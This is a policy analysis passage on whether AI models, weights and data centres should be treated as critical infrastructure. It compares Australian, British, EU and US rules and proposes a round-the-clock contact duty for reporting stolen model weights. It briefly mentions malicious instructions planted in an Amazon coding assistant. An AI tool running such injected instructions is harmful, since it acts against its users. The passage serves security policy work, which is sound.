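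Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers eleven sectors, including data storage and processing. In that sector, it applies to a storage or processing provider that serves a government or handles important data for another critical company. The Act counts computer programs and data as assets, so a model running in Sydney might qualify if government departments use it to process their data, though this reading appears untested.

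Companies must report the most serious cyber incidents to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, within 12 hours. If a company can't or won't deal with a serious attack, the government can, as a last resort, have the directorate intervene in its systems, even without the company's consent. The prime minister and the defence minister must both agree.

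The United States has 16 critical infrastructure sectors, none of them specifically for AI. Cloud providers belong to the information technology sector, which CISA leads, and AI developers arguably do too, because they make software. Companies in the sector get contacts and help but have few duties, at least until the CIRCIA reporting rule takes effect.

### Which agencies could be focal points

The British and Australian cyber agencies look like the strongest candidates because companies' incident reports already reach them or soon will. Under the British Bill, a company would notify its regulator and the NCSC at the same time. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) also promises a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, which could advise the NCSC on what an alert means. However, the NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and the Australian Signals Directorate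 is itself an intelligence agency, so the Chinese government might be wary of telling either of them much.

In the EU, NIS2 requires each country to have a single point of contact for other member states and an incident team that is always available. The AI Office in Brussels knows the developers better, but it was not set up to answer calls at night. An alerting body would probably need the national teams' contact details and the AI Office's expertise.

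Britain may also limit which countries its focal point can share information with. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the government wants to restrict international sharing under the Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If that restriction applied to alerts, the NCSC could tell Ireland, but not Brazil or Malaysia, about a stolen model.

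### The proposal for a seventeenth American sector

In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit, called on the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) applies four tests that CISA had proposed for new sectors:

1. Its parts serve a common function for the economy, government or society.
2. Disrupting it would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health.
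3. Existing rules don't adequately manage its risks.
4. It would benefit from the coordination that comes with the label.

ARI concludes that AI meets all four. Its proposed sector includes models and their weights, data centres, specialised chips and the services that deliver models to customers. Covering data centres alone isn't enough, because AI tools can be compromised without anything going wrong in a data centre. In one of ARI's examples, from July 2025, an attacker inserted malicious instructions into an Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error stopped them from running.

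In 2024 the White House declined to make space or the bioeconomy a critical infrastructure sector. Officials said that space was already part of too many sectors for a separate one to make sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks weren't unique enough. ARI replies that AI has no comparable regulator and faces unusual threats, such as the theft of weights. The threats are unusual, but the objection to a space sector also applies to AI, since banks, power companies and government departments all use AI.

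A bigger difficulty is that US law defines critical infrastructure by the harm that its "incapacity or destruction" would do. Iran's attack on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 fits that idea. A theft of model weights doesn't, because the harm comes from the thief having a working copy, and the developer can still serve every customer as before.

Lawmakers can write the duties more broadly than the definition. The British Bill would cover security incidents that cause no immediate disruption. The amendment paper for UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that its definition of a data-centre incident included events that "could have had" a significant impact, which would bring in near misses. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed deleting those words. In TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), the opposition spokesman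 Ben Spencer instead proposed broadening the reports by asking companies to say whether an incident involved a new type of machine-learning failure, even one they had prevented. That would help an agency identify the reports that AI developers in other countries need to hear about.

ARI's recommendations call for an "AI-specific" lead agency. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote them, says in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that CISA makes the most sense because it already leads eight sectors and works across departments. Two former officials quoted in the article, Matt Hayden and Bob Kolasky, expect the government to cover leading AI models or companies eventually. Hayden predicts that agencies will fight over who leads. Kolasky warns against simply telling AI companies to function like the existing sectors, which he says are "all over the place".

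No designation appears to have followed by early December, and CISA's leadership seems to favour a different approach. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, said in March that agencies shouldn't stick rigidly to traditional lead roles (CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up*). GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that he wants to focus on specific "crown jewels" instead of broad sectors. A frontier model could count as a crown jewel even if no new sector were created. CISA's director can also add individual companies to existing sectors through ANCHOR-CI, the new forum for infrastructure companies.

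### What designation would gain and cost

Designation would help an alert system mainly because the developer and its agency would know each other before an emergency, and the agency could have a legal right to be called. In the United States, designated companies can also get real-time threat intelligence and free help with incidents. ARI wants intelligence agencies to assess the risks to AI and share what they legally can with the industry.

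But the American label doesn't guarantee any of this. Some sectors' cybersecurity plans are more than ten years old, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026), and GAO, the congressional watchdog, found gaps in the guidance that lead agencies use to assess AI risks. Space companies have organised without being designated a sector. Samuel Visner of the Space ISAC told Congress that the organisation opened a watch centre in 2023, has announced hubs in four other countries and has an agreement with NATO (Visner (2026)). This is the organisation's own account, but it suggests that AI companies can start organising without the label.

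Designation also adds regulators. In Britain, the provider would answer to the Information Commissioner for its cloud service and to two more authorities for its buildings. In the United States, another lead agency could add to the confusion over whom to call.

Small firms would find compliance harder. If it cost $2 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company earning $50 million and 0.01% for one earning $20 billion. ARI also proposes that the government list the most important AI companies and give them priority for its resources. Customers could easily see a place on that list as a sign of safety, which would help the largest developers keep their lead.

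The most serious drawback of designation for an international link may be tighter national control. ARI presents designation largely as a way to protect American AI from foreign adversaries. An agency with that mission would probably hesitate to tell an alerting body with Chinese members how thieves got past an American developer's security.

CISA may also be too weak for the job. It has lost about a third of its staff since early 2025. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the agency never replaced its chief AI officer and wasn't among the first to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. An industry source told Axios that companies now find it harder to know whom to contact there. Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes an administration proposal to transfer core functions to the states. That would make matters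 worse, because an alerting body can't treat fifty state offices as one focal point. Britain has a milder version of the problem. In November, a House of Lords committee urged ministers to give regulators enough resources to enforce the rules (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

### A duty to answer the phone

A government could get much of the benefit with a far narrower law. It could require every frontier developer, and every company that rents out AI chips, to keep someone reachable at all hours and give that person's phone number to the national cyber agency. Drug companies in the EU already have to provide such a contact for safety problems.

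Staffing a desk around the clock takes at least five people, since a week has 168 hours. A phone that staff take turns carrying would cost much less, about $52,000 a year at an allowance of $1,000 a week, and small firms could share an answering service. The duty could therefore also apply to a small company with a handful of servers, which the British thresholds would leave out and where thieves might well run a stolen model.

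Whoever answers the phone would need the authority to preserve a disk or disconnect a customer, or be able to reach someone with that authority within a few minutes. The agency should also make occasional unannounced test calls, because phone lists go out of date quickly.

With such a law, the Malaysian authorities could reach the company hosting the stolen weights on Saturday night instead of Monday morning. But companies won't necessarily call a hotline just because it exists. OpenAI emailed a general public inbox about the Medicare portal even though Australia already had a 24-hour cyber hotline. The law should also require companies to call the agency about a few clearly defined events, starting with stolen weights.

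Those two duties would probably give an alert system most of what it could gain from designation. They would do little to help the operator of a data centre hit by a drone, who needs police protection, replacement equipment and priority for electricity. Full designation makes more sense for that problem, and governments can decide on it separately.
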